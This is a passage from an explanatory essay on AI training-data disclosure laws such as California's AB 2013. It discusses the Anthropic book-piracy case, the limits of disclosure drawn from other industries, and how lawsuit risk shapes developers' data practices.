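In the Anthropic case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described engineers repeatedly testing different selections of books to see which produced a better model. Anthropic came to value well-edited writing, and it first turned to pirate libraries to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog". These reasons explain the company's choices far better than a list of sources could, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU template would have required Anthropic to publish them.

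But Orr's criticism applies less to people with a specific question. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book does not need to know why. Explanations are also harder to check than facts, and a company could easily write flattering ones. In the United States, a duty to explain would be more open to a free-speech challenge than a duty to list sources. Internal emails, which courts and regulators can sometimes obtain, are probably better evidence of motives than a statement written for publication.

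### Does disclosure change what developers do?

There is little direct evidence yet, because the laws are new and most summaries are vague. Shen and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from other industries, where disclosure has often had disappointing results. For example, American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure changes conduct only if people understand it, have alternatives, and can put enough pressure on companies to improve their practices instead of their paperwork.

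Food labels have sometimes met these conditions. After the United States required labels to list trans fat in 2006, many manufacturers removed it from their recipes. Shoppers had one number to look at and a good reason to want it low, and manufacturers could use other fats.

Training data is harder to change. Leading developers collect as much of the public web as they can, so customers who object may have no comparable chatbot to switch to. They have more choice among image generators. A design studio that wants one trained only on licensed pictures can consider Bria AI, which says it uses nothing else.

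What is known suggests that AI companies respond more to the risk of being sued. Meta stopped naming its datasets around the time authors sued over Books3. Anthropic became reluctant to train on pirated books "for legal reasons" and began looking for books to buy in February 2024, months before authors sued it and before California passed AB 2013. Disclosure could therefore change companies' conduct indirectly, by increasing the risk of lawsuits.

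The duty to publish may also lead companies to examine their own data. Morrison Foerster advises developers to audit the sources of their training data to comply with AB 2013, and a company that does so could find pirated or private material before it trains its next model.
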